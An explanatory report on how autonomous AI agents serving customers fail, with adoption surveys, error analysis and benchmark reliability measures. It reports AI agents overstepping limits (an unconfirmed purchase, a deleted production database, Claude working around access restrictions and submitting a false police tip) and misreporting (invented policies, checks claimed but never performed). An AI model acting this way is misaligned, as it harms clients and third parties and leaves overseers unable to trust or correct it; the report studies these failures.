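# Risks of Autonomous AI Agents That Serve Clients or Make Decisions About Them

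## What is an AI agent that serves clients or decides about them?

An AI agent is a system in which a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) chooses and carries out a series of actions with software tools to reach a goal. Organisations use agents to answer customers, process documents and reset passwords, and a few plan to let them start payments or approve outcomes for customers. The client is the person or firm that an agent serves or makes decisions about, such as a customer, applicant, patient or investor. The deployer is the organisation that puts the agent into use, often a bank, shop or insurer that buys the underlying model from a separate developer.

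Definitions of an AI agent differ on borderline cases. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent failures, reserves the term for a system that receives a broad goal from a person, breaks it into smaller tasks, acts through tools, revises its plan based on the results, and continues until it reaches the goal or a stopping point. The system must also act much more often than people check it, so a program that waits for approval at every step would hardly qualify.

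### From message to payment

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, describes the core of an agent as a loop of planning, acting and observing the outcome. The model produces text, including requests to use tools. A tool is any function that the agent can call to read data or to act, such as one that searches a customer database or sends a payment through a payment system. Surrounding software, called the harness, carries out each request and returns the result to the model as text.

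Suppose a customer writes to an online shop that her £40 kettle arrived cracked and that she wants her money back.

1. The harness gives the model her message, together with the shop's standing instructions, its refund policy and a list of the available tools.
2. The model writes a request to look up the order. The harness queries the database and returns the result: one kettle, £40, a card payment, delivery six days ago.
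3. The policy requires a photograph of damaged goods, so the model writes to ask for one, and the customer uploads it.
4. The model compares the case with the policy and requests the refund tool, filling in the order number and the amount.
5. The payment system sends £40 to the card and returns a confirmation number.
6. The model reads the confirmation, writes to tell the customer, and ends the run.

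A run's trajectory is its full sequence of messages, tool calls and results. No programmer fixed the order in advance. If the database had returned two kettles, or a delivery date outside the refund period, the model would have had to ask a question, refuse, or escalate the case to a person. Later steps build on earlier ones, so if the lookup returns the wrong order, the agent can complete every later step without further error and still make the wrong payment.

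Here, as in Reid and colleagues' work, words such as "plan" and "choose" describe output that people would associate with planning if a person had produced it. They do not imply human-like understanding or intent.

### Chatbots and scoring rules

A chatbot that only answers would respond to the same complaint by explaining the refund policy and perhaps linking to a form. Someone else would then decide whether to issue the refund. The system becomes an agent if the same model is given a refund tool and a loop in which to use it.

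A fixed scoring rule also differs from an agent because it applies one formula to the same fields every time, so its designers can work out beforehand what it will do with any applicant. A lender's scorecard, for example, might add points for income, subtract points for missed payments and approve everyone above a cut-off. It can decide an application with no employee involved. An agent handling the same application might open the bank statements, find a month missing, request it, and then use the scorecard as one tool among several. The agent's model determines the order of these steps and how much weight each finding gets.

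These distinctions are less clear in products on the market. Reid and colleagues consulted online marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups in mid-2026 and found that customer-facing agents were mostly tightly scoped. A typical one follows a handbook of procedures, answers only from documents it retrieves, and refuses when it finds no relevant source. It was not yet clear to them what a flexible, highly autonomous agent would be good for in that role.

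### The work agents do

The table gives one illustrative task for each of the main roles.

| Role | Example | What is at stake for the client |
|---|---|---|
| Customer support | A shop's agent refunds a cracked kettle | Money, orders, subscriptions |
| Account recovery | A help-desk agent checks a locked-out user's identity and resets the password | Control of the account |
| Advice | A broker's agent suggests moving savings from shares into bonds | The client's own next decision |
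| Trade execution | An agent analyses the market and sells a holding | The value of a portfolio |
| Claims | An insurer's agent reads a repair invoice and approves or queries the payout | Whether the insurer pays, and how much |
| Credit | A lender's agent gathers bank statements and declines a loan | Access to borrowing |
| Hiring | An employer's agent ranks applications and rejects the lowest | The chance of an interview |

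The kettle buyer and the locked-out user set the agent's task themselves. When someone applies for a loan or a job, the lender or employer sets the task, and the applicant may not know that an agent was involved.

Finance has a more official list from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms in the United States. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026), a one-page chart from January, distinguishes six kinds. Conversational agents take a request in text or speech and carry it out across several systems, which covers most customer support and account recovery. Process automation agents run business workflows and make decisions within set limits. Trade execution agents analyse markets, generate strategies and place trades. Fraud detection agents and surveillance agents search for suspicious activity. They don't need to communicate with clients, but their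 alerts could delay a payment. Software development agents write and test code, and affect clients only through the programs they help to build.

FINRA's list has no separate category for advice, and credit and hiring are largely outside its field. The list also does not measure use. *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a FINRA post by Ruppert, sets out the same six types, drawn from conversations with member firms, and describes them as kinds that the industry "is beginning to explore".

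### Degrees of human review

Deployers decide how much of an agent's work a person checks, and when. In the strictest arrangement, a person approves every action, so the agent prepares the kettle refund and an employee issues it. A looser arrangement requires approval only for some actions. For example, the harness might pause when a refund exceeds £100 or the customer changed her card details that morning. Refunds may also go out immediately, with a supervisor reading a sample of trajectories at the end of the week. In the least strict arrangement, a person checks the agent's work only if a client complains.

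One agent can work under several of these arrangements at once. The shop might let it look up orders freely and pay small refunds subject to a later check, but require approval for large ones. Calling a product "autonomous" therefore isn't very informative without naming the action. FINRA leaves the choice to firms. *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that they consider where to place a "human in the loop" and how to track and restrict an agent's actions.

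### How widely organisations use them

The most useful current figures come from British finance, because they separate agents by how freely they act. The sector's regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), published their fourth survey on the subject, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October. Of the 105 firms that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents and another 14% planned to within a year, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). A firm can appear more than once in the breakdown below.

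| What the firm's agents do | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Support human decisions | 80% |
| Execute actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Act with human approval for certain actions | 22% |
| Start and execute actions with limited real-time human involvement | 2% |

Work that touches clients was less common. DIGIT reports that 16% of the firms used agents for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to. No more than 9% used agents, or planned to in the coming year, to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes. The survey is small and self-reported, so its percentages describe the participants better than the sector. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades alone, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Financial Times.

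Similar caution appears elsewhere. *Companies Trust AI’s Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026), a survey report from a payments trade publication, found that every wholesale firm and 90% of retailers limited their agents to looking things up. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents most often reported scaling agents in IT, knowledge management and software engineering, which are mainly internal work.

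Some surveys report much higher figures. Salesforce, which sells AI agents, reports in *State of Service* that 66% of customer-service organisations use agentic AI, up from 39% in spring 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, found that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave them autonomy, according to Banking Dive. Given the British regulators' 2%, the 93% almost certainly reflects a looser meaning of autonomy, which could include an agent executing a routine step within fixed rules. AI use is also much lower in the wider economy than in any of these surveys. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper with nationally representative data, found that only 18% of American firms used AI of any kind in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026.

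Agents are already common in large firms, but agents that move a client's money or settle a client's case with little supervision are still rare, though this may change. *The Mills Review*, the FCA's study of AI's future in retail finance, describes firms moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. The regulator's reviewer also expects consumers to have their own agents soon.

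### Wrong sentences and wrong actions

If a chatbot misstates the refund period, the customer can check the policy and an employee can apologise. Syed and colleagues point out that the same underlying mistake is harder to undo once the model can act in a financial account or a clinical workflow, and that an agent may repeat or compound it before anyone notices. Speed makes this worse. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, told Reuters that the new risks come primarily from "the ability for something to be done at pace" (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025).

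Some of an agent's actions are harder to reverse than others. A shop that refunds £400 instead of £40 can try to recover the difference. A help desk that resets a password for an impostor can reset it again an hour later, but by then the impostor may have emptied the account. An employer may agree to reconsider a rejected job applicant after it has already filled the post. Syed and colleagues sort deployments by whether the harm they can cause is reversible. Their top tier, for irreversible harm, includes healthcare, critical infrastructure and legal systems. The tier below, for significant but recoverable harm, includes hiring and the management of financial accounts. The impostor example suggests that some account work belongs in the top tier.

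An agent that only gives advice can still cause harm. If a client sells her shares on its bad advice, correcting the advice later won't undo her loss. But she had a chance to check the advice before selling, and an agent that places the trade itself removes that chance.

### Error, opacity and compromise

Failures that hurt clients fall into three broad groups. An error is a wrong answer or action by the agent when nobody has interfered with it. Opacity means that the client, the deployer or an auditor cannot establish why the agent acted as it did. Compromise means that an outsider influences what the agent does or gains access to what it can reach, for instance through prompt injection, which is text written to make the model follow the outsider's instructions instead of the deployer's.

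FINRA's oversight report lists seven risks of AI agents and notes that FINRA's existing rules still apply. The seven risks only partly match the three groups.

| FINRA's risk | Meaning | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | A general-purpose agent lacks the expertise the task requires | Error |
| Rewards and reinforcement | A badly designed reward steers the agent towards results that harm investors, firms or markets | Error |
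| Scope and authority | The agent exceeds what its user permitted or intended | Error, or compromise if an outsider causes it |
| Auditability and transparency | Reasoning over many steps makes an outcome hard to trace or explain | Opacity |
| Data sensitivity | The agent unintentionally stores, discloses or misuses confidential data | Error, or compromise if an outsider causes it |
| Autonomy | The agent acts without human validation and approval | None |
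| General risks of generative AI | Bias, hallucination (false statements in the form of fact) and loss of privacy | Hallucination is error; the others fit poorly |

Autonomy is not itself a failure, since an unsupervised agent may pay every refund correctly, but when it does make a mistake, nobody is there to catch it before it affects the client. Bias may be visible only when somebody compares many decisions, because a hiring agent can treat each application in a way that looks defensible and still turn down one group more often than another. Privacy also cuts across the categories, and Syed and colleagues give it one of its own. In one of their examples, an agent recalls a previous user's health data in a new session. The current user may get a perfectly good answer while the previous user is harmed.

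Whether something counts as an error can also depend on whose goal it is judged against. Suppose a shop rewards its agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to refuse valid refunds. The agent performs well by the shop's measure, but a customer with a cracked kettle loses the £40 refund that the policy entitled her to.

The largest gap in FINRA's list is the risk that an attacker compromises the agent. None of the seven items mentions attackers, and the one on data covers only unintentional disclosure. Elsewhere in the same chapter, FINRA tells firms to consider how criminals might use AI against them or their customers, but a compliance officer who used only the agent list could overlook the impostor at the help desk.

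## Why do agents give wrong answers and take wrong actions?

An agent can err at any point between the client's request and the final action, even when no one is attacking it. It may invent a fact, work from the wrong document, misapply the right one, call the wrong tool, lose an instruction, repeat a step, or do something nobody authorised. These errors are often hard to spot as they happen, because the model's text stays fluent and a tool reports success whenever it has carried out a valid request, even if it was the wrong request.

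### Invented facts and policies

A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. A false sentence about a company's rules can be as likely to come next as a true one, and predicting text doesn't involve checking it against the company's records. For example, when a guest asks about late check-out, a hotel's agent may answer that it costs £20 until 2 p.m. That would be normal at many hotels, but this one doesn't offer late check-out.

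In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming tool from the company Anysphere, found that logging in on one machine logged them out on another. One of them emailed customer support and received a reply signed "Sam", which said that Cursor worked with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as eWeek reported. Anysphere had no such policy, and Sam was an AI bot. The user posted the answer on Reddit, where others took it as official confirmation of a change. Many programmers switch between machines all day, so the rule would have made Cursor much less useful to them. Fortune described reports of users cancelling their subscriptions, as does *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm from AI, but neither gives a number.

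Michael Truell, a co-founder of Anysphere, then wrote on Reddit that the policy did not exist. Particle.news' *Cursor AI's Support Bot Hallucination Leads to User Cancellations* reports that the real cause was a bug that ended sessions on slow connections, and that the company fixed it, announced refunds and began to label support replies written by AI.

The invented rule was convincing because it explained exactly what the user had noticed. It also made a fixable bug look like a deliberate decision. The customers who left had acted on Sam's false explanation; Sam had not changed anyone's account. Similarly, an Air Canada passenger bought a ticket after the airline's chatbot misstated its refund rules.

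Agents can invent results as well as rules. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined failed runs and found agents that reported lookups or checks they had never performed. Some gave a tool a placeholder instead of a real access key or file path, and the tool then reported success. An insurer's agent that failed this way might tell a driver that the garage had confirmed her repair invoice when the agent had never contacted the garage.

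### Wrong documents and misread rules

Deployers try to limit how much an agent makes up by having it answer from documents. The harness searches a collection for passages that resemble the client's question and adds them to the model's input, a technique called retrieval. The typical customer-facing agent that Reid and colleagues found on the market works this way.

When an agent answers from documents it retrieves, a search that returns the wrong document can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a bank raised its fee for transfers abroad from £5 to £12 in March but left the old price list in the collection. A customer who asks in June may get the old fee. The search might also return the current list for business accounts when she has a personal one. In both cases the model accurately copies a genuine bank document, so a check that only compares the answer with its source will pass it. Until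 somebody removes the old list, every customer who asks the same question can get the same wrong fee.

An agent can also find the right document but misapply it. A lender's policy might count income after tax, averaged over three months. If the agent instead uses the gross figure from the latest payslip, it may approve a loan that the applicant cannot afford. If her pay was unusually low that month, the same mistake could lead it to decline a loan that she could repay.

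New York City's chatbot for business owners gave answers that would have led them to break the law. The city introduced it in October 2023, using Microsoft's AI service, to answer questions about starting and running a business. The news organisation The Markup tested it in March 2024. According to the chatbot, landlords did not have to accept tenants who paid with housing vouchers, employers could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops could refuse cash. All three practices were illegal in New York. Mayor Eric Adams's administration kept the chatbot online and strengthened the warning that its answers might be wrong. In January 2026 Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, announced that the city would shut down the chatbot, which he considered practically unusable, to save money.

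Outsiders could not tell whether the search had missed the relevant law, the model had misread it, or the answer had no source at all. Knowing the cause would help someone repair the system, but it makes no difference to an owner who relies on the answer. The chatbot only answered questions, so it could cause harm only if an owner acted on what it wrote. That harm would have fallen mostly on others, such as a tenant whom a landlord turned away or a waiter who lost part of her tips. The Markup documented wrong answers but did not document anyone losing money because of them.

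### Wrong tools, lost context and repeated actions

An agent that can act can also make mistakes in its tool calls. A payment system can check that the amount is a number and that the account exists, but it usually can't check what the client was owed. If an insurer's agent settles a £1,250 repair and doesn't deduct the £250 that the customer must pay, the payment still passes those checks. Choosing the wrong tool can be worse. If a hotel guest wants to move her stay by a day, and the agent cancels the booking and makes a new one instead of using the tool that changes dates, someone else may take the room in the meantime.

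Agents can also go wrong on long tasks because the model works only from the text that the harness gives it at each step. The harness may summarize or drop earlier messages. An investor might tell her broker's agent at the start not to sell her shares in her employer before April, because selling earlier would increase her tax. If the summary includes her wish to hold fewer shares but omits the date, the agent can follow the summary exactly and sell in March, leaving her with more tax to pay. Wang and colleagues point to Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which models run a simulated vending business for a very long time. Every model tested had runs that went off course because it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops.

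Agents can cause losses by repeating a step that moves money. Suppose a customer asks her bank's agent to pay £900 in rent. The payment goes through, but the confirmation never arrives, so the agent tries again and the second £900 overdraws her account. Conventional programs avoid this by attaching a unique key to each payment, so that the receiving system can recognise and ignore a duplicate. Wang and colleagues explain that this method is less reliable with agents because the model writes the request again for each attempt. The second version may differ from the first, so a key computed from the first may not match it. An agent can also repeat payments it has already made if software restores it to an earlier point after a crash.

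### Actions beyond the authority given

Agents often have access to more than they are authorized to use. For example, an agent may have a customer's saved card details or an administrator's password without anyone's consent to use them for a particular purpose.

In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, asked Operator, OpenAI's agent for carrying out tasks in a web browser, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Instead of only searching, Operator ordered a dozen through the grocery service Instacart and charged his card $31.43, including fees and a tip. OpenAI had designed Operator to ask for confirmation before any purchase, and it acknowledged that this safeguard had failed. The company withdrew Operator later that year, after building the same abilities into ChatGPT.

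Fowler lost little money and noticed the charge quickly. But every step Operator took was a plausible part of shopping for eggs, and the site accepted the order because the account and card were genuine. Operator's error was to treat a request to find something as permission to buy it. An agent with access to a brokerage account could make the same error and place a trade when someone had only asked about a share.

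The deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026 did far more damage. PocketOS sells software that rental businesses, mainly car rental firms, use for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that some of these businesses had subscribed for five years and could not operate without the software.

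On 24 April, PocketOS was using Cursor's coding agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for a task in its staging environment, where developers test changes away from the live system. The agent used an access token with broad permissions to delete a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, according to the AI Incident Database. The volume held the live production database that customers depended on. The same request also deleted the volume-level backups, and the whole deletion took nine seconds.

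When customers arrived to collect cars from the rental firms, staff could not match them with their bookings, TechRound reported. Staff also could not retrieve stored customer data, and new sign-ups stopped working. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-written entry in the organisation's incident monitor, lists a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. At least some of the loss was temporary, as Railway later helped to recover the data and patch its safeguards, according to the AI Incident Database.

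PocketOS had not given this agent any work with clients. A coding agent can therefore harm clients through the data a service runs on, as well as through the programs it helps build. Two companies stood between the agent and a driver at the rental counter, and neither the driver nor the rental firm had any say in what the agent could access.

How much of this was the agent's fault is debatable. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane blamed "systemic failures" more than the mistaken command itself, and that the agent had production-level access to Railway. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the same misjudgment would have deleted a test copy. The agent produced what Crane called a written confession, but that text is poor evidence of the cause because the model generated it after the event, when he asked it to explain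 itself.

### Harm to people outside the task

An agent that works on the open web can also affect people who have no connection with its user. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes several such cases involving its Claude models. In tests and internal work, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool it used to fetch pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies.

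The most serious case for third parties began on 18 July. Anthropic had set Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there as a possible witness and wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", adding the name of a street from the page. The page contained no description of a suspect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

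The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything "destructive", but they did not prohibit submitting forms. "Destructive" presumably meant damaging to a website, which a false witness statement is not.

The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective received it. Anthropic found the tip in its test records on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the submission, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The department called the delay unacceptable. In a statement carried by Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), it said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators".

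Anthropic judged the real-world impact of all these cases to be minimal. That is a fair description of what happened, but in Philadelphia the impact was minimal because a spam filter blocked the tip. If the filter had let it through and the department's own review had missed it, officers might have spent time looking for a person the model had made up.

In one test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but it submitted several because it expected another confirmation page. Novaknown, citing The New York Times, reports that Claude's agents also sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which processed none of them.

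Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to what it calls persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task as given. This explains the fee-gated data and the shortened links well. It explains the police tip less well, because no restriction was blocking Claude in that case, and Anthropic itself says the model seemed to be producing example content. The premature form submissions seem to have a third cause, a wrong guess about how a website works. A deployer would need more than one remedy to prevent all of these.

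The disclosure does not show how common such actions are. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that Anthropic investigated its own products and did not publish the number of incidents, the number of records it reviewed or the share of runs affected. The company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

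### How errors accumulate

Each of these errors may be rare at any single step, but a long run has many steps. If all *n* steps of a run have to succeed, and each succeeds with probability *p* regardless of how the others turn out, the whole run succeeds with probability *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. With 99% success per step, a run of 50 steps succeeds with probability 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 60%.

Agents can also notice and correct mistakes. If an agent corrects a share *r* of its errors before they do damage, the chance of an uncorrected error at each step is (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*). When *r* is 80%, that chance falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the 50-step run succeeds about 90% of the time.

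| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59.9% | 7.7% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 36.6% |
| 99%, with 80% of errors repaired | 98.0% | 90.5% | 81.9% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 90.5% |

Even short runs produce many errors when there are enough of them. The kettle refund took six steps, so if the agent got each step right 99% of the time, it would get the whole refund right about 94% of the time. A shop that handled 10,000 such complaints a month would get nearly 600 wrong.

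The formula shows how quickly small error rates add up, but real errors are not independent. For one thing, they cluster in difficult cases. If every step fails for the one customer in a hundred whose record is corrupted, and every step works for the other 99, the success rate per step is still 99%, but 99% of runs succeed instead of 60%. The average rate per step is therefore a poor guide to how many runs succeed unless one also knows how the errors are spread. Benchmarks that score complete tasks avoid this problem.

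Dependence between steps can also harm the client, as when one wrong lookup early in the kettle refund leads to a wrong payment. An agent that reviews its own work using the same wrong information is likely to find no mistakes.

This makes the 80% repair rate the weakest assumption in the calculation. A badly formed tool call produces an error message, so the agent can try again, but a plausible invented policy produces none. Suppose that 80% of errors trigger a message, and that the agent repairs all of those and none of the others. The run still succeeds about 90% of the time, but every remaining failure happens without an error message, and the client may be the first person to notice it.

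### Where errors enter long runs

In one failed run in a simulated software company, an agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague named Alex Turner, then copy the code and start a server. The agent opened the administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of searching the staff directory. It then sent a different colleague a question addressed to Alex, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with nothing copied and the account still under the wrong name.

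Wang and colleagues use this run as the opening example in their November 2026 study, which traces errors back to where they began. They took failed runs from two public collections. Most were attempts to answer research questions using web pages, files and code. Claude annotated each run, following a written procedure with 38 fields. It had to find the earliest error that led to the final failure and cite the exact step. The results cover 95 failed runs by six systems in which several agents work together.

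The faults appeared early in the runs. In the larger collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median fault appeared 18% of the way through, and the visible failure followed after another 67% of the run. Human annotators had earlier marked the step they considered decisive in each of these runs. In 37 of them, the new analysis placed the origin of the failure before that step, usually because a plan or a list of facts already contained the false assumption the agent later acted on. An earlier study of 1,794 coding-agent runs, which Wang and colleagues cite, found the same long gap between first error and symptom.

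| How the fault began | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Wrong decision despite adequate information | 42% |
| Invented fact, result or tool input | 26% |
| Misread or ignored observation | 11% |
| Faulty handover between agents | 8% |
| Faulty connection to a tool | 7% |
| Defective instructions from the start | 4% |
| Problem in an outside system | 1% |

In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the trajectory contradicted the error before the run failed, so missing information was rarely the main problem. Agents acted on that evidence in only seven of those runs. In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent, whose job was to verify the distances to some gyms, noted that the figures were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

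Noticing a problem did not solve it either. In 29 runs, an agent, a tool or a verifier flagged a problem. Agents responded in 34 runs, including some where nothing had been formally flagged, mostly by making a new plan or trying again. None of these responses fully removed the error, and four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agent got stuck again in a slightly different way. In 74 of the 95 runs, agents kept and reused a false belief or other faulty information, which is the strongest direct evidence against treating errors as independent.

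These figures don't give a repair rate for the formula, because the sample contains only failed runs and so leaves out every case in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. An AI model did the annotating, and the study reports no check of its agreement with human annotators, although the step it marked as the error's origin was within one step of the humans' decisive step in 59% of the runs that could be compared. The collections date from 2025, so newer models may fail less often or in other ways. The collections also contain hardly any work that serves clients. In 92 runs no action touched a shared or outside system, so the study cannot show how agents deal with a payment that has already gone out.

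Subject to those limits, the study suggests why restarting an agent often doesn't help. Returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. The agent would have repeated the fault in another 56 runs, because it lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop. A separate reviewer that reads the evidence the agent ignored could have addressed 74% of the failures, and settling the task's terms at the start could have addressed 67%. Both figures are judgments based on records of past runs, and the researchers did not rerun the agents with these controls.

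Some wrong answers came from the software surrounding the agents. In 26 of the 58 runs of one system in the larger collection, the model provider's content filter blocked a request and stopped the agent that coordinated the others. In 25 of those 26 runs, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that none of the agents had written. Human annotators had blamed 21 of those failures on an agent other than the coordinator, most often the one that browsed the web. If this happened at an insurer, a customer could receive a decision on her claim that was only the software's default output after a crash, and staff would not find the cause in the model's reasoning.

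## How reliable are current agents at work for clients?

In simulated customer service, the best agents of 2026 complete roughly 80% to 99% of requests, depending on the type of work. Reliability also covers whether the same request succeeds every time, whether a client's wording changes the result, and how much harm the failures do. Average completion rates don't measure these properties, and agents have improved on some of them far more than on others.

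### Two agents with the same average

Suppose two insurers each test an agent, and both agents settle 90% of claims correctly. The first insurer's agent has a 90% chance of settling any given claim correctly. The second insurer's agent always settles 90% of claims correctly and always gets the other 10% wrong, perhaps because it misreads policies that cover two drivers.

Researchers distinguish these cases with pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all *k* independent attempts at the same task, averaged over the tasks. For the first agent, pass^5 is 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, while for the second it is 0.90 because its results are the same on every attempt.

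Outcome consistency is another way to tell agents apart. If *p* is an agent's success rate on one task, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 when it succeeds half the time. The agent's score is its mean consistency over all tasks.

| | Every claim succeeds 90% of the time | Nine claims in ten always succeed, the tenth never does |
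|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| All five attempts succeed (pass^5) | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| At least one of five attempts succeeds (pass@5) | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.64 | 1 |

Pass@5 suits agents that write code, because a programmer can test five versions and keep one that works, but an agent serving an insurer's customer usually gets only one attempt.

The second agent is easier for the insurer to manage. Once staff discover that it mishandles two-driver policies, they can take those claims themselves and leave the rest to the agent. The first agent's errors don't fall into a group of claims that staff could take over. A customer with a two-driver policy may still prefer the first agent, because it would probably get her claim right on a second attempt, whereas the second would get it wrong however often she asked. Consistency is therefore worth having only together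 with a high success rate, since an agent that fails at everything also scores 1 for consistency.

Many people make the same claim as somebody else. With the first agent, two neighbours with identical policies and storm damage would get different results 18% of the time.

### A simulated service desk

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k and a simulated service desk for measuring it. Many developers and researchers now use τ-bench to test customer-service agents. The original version has two settings, an online shop with 115 tasks and an airline with 50, each with a database, tools and a written policy. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent cannot see.

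In one task the customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent passes if it arranges the return of the bottle with a refund to her credit card, changes nothing else in the database, and mentions both $54.04 and $41.64 in its messages.

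Software grades the agent by comparing the final database with the one outcome that the policy and the customer's wishes allow. The conversation can differ from run to run, so repeating a task shows whether the agent copes with ordinary variation. This check misses some faults. If the agent returned the bottle without first asking Davis to confirm, it would break the shop's policy and still pass.

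To estimate pass^k, researchers run a task *n* times, count the *c* successes, and work out what share of all possible groups of *k* runs contains only successes:

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), averaged over the tasks

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. If six of eight runs succeed, 15 of the 28 possible pairs consist of two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.54.

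The 2024 results are long out of date, but they show what pass^8, the chance of completing a task in all eight of eight runs, adds to an average success rate. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks, and its pass^8 was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been only 2% if every task had had the same 61% chance of success, and 61% if the same tasks had failed every time and the rest had always succeeded. GPT-4o's score was between these because it completed some tasks nearly every time, while its results on others varied from run to run.

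### Errors in the answer key

τ-bench turned out to contain many mistakes of its own. Cuadron and colleagues found in 2025 that 24 of the 50 airline tasks had faults, as Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues report in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Some answer keys had the wrong passenger details, and others required the agent to cancel flights that the policy forbade it to cancel, according to Princeton University's *Benchmark*. Other tasks were ambiguous, or asked for something impossible because the date had already passed. The corrected airline test keeps the remaining 26 tasks.

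The faults had a large effect on scores. At a very high reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 67.7% of runs on the 26 corrected tasks but 51.6% on all 50, according to Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*. Faulty answer keys also made agents look overconfident, because an agent that was right and reported high confidence could still be marked as failing.

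Mistakes in test tasks can also raise scores. In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) adapted a later, revised version of τ-bench for Japanese and found that about 10% of its airline and shop tasks were still invalid. In some of these, the customer has several payment cards and no instruction about which to use, so the agent passes only if it happens to pick the card in the answer key.

Yano and colleagues also found that the scoring software treated an empty reply from the agent as a technical fault. It retried the run up to three times, then left it out of the results if the problem continued. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, ended half of its airline runs with an empty reply and still scored 93.3%. When the researchers counted empty and malformed output as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, while the strongest models' scores changed little. An empty reply is a failure for the client,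 so a deployer choosing a small, cheap model should check whether its advertised score counts empty replies as failures.

### The Princeton reliability study

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University have made the broadest attempt so far to measure agents' reliability separately from their success rate. They divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill. Consistency is whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Predictability is whether its stated confidence shows when it will fail. Safety, which they define narrowly, is how often it breaks rules and how serious the results are.

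The study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The team tested them on the 26 corrected airline tasks and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning through several steps. The airline tasks are closer to work for clients.

The protocol called for five runs of each task under identical conditions. The team then changed the conditions in three ways:

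- In the fault tests, each tool call had a 20% chance of running into an artificial fault, such as a timeout or a server error. The agent could often recover by retrying.
- Another set of runs changed the format of data and tools, for example by renaming fields or writing 14:00 as 2:00 PM.
- GPT-4o wrote five paraphrases of each task's instructions, which imitated real users with typos, abbreviations and unfinished sentences.

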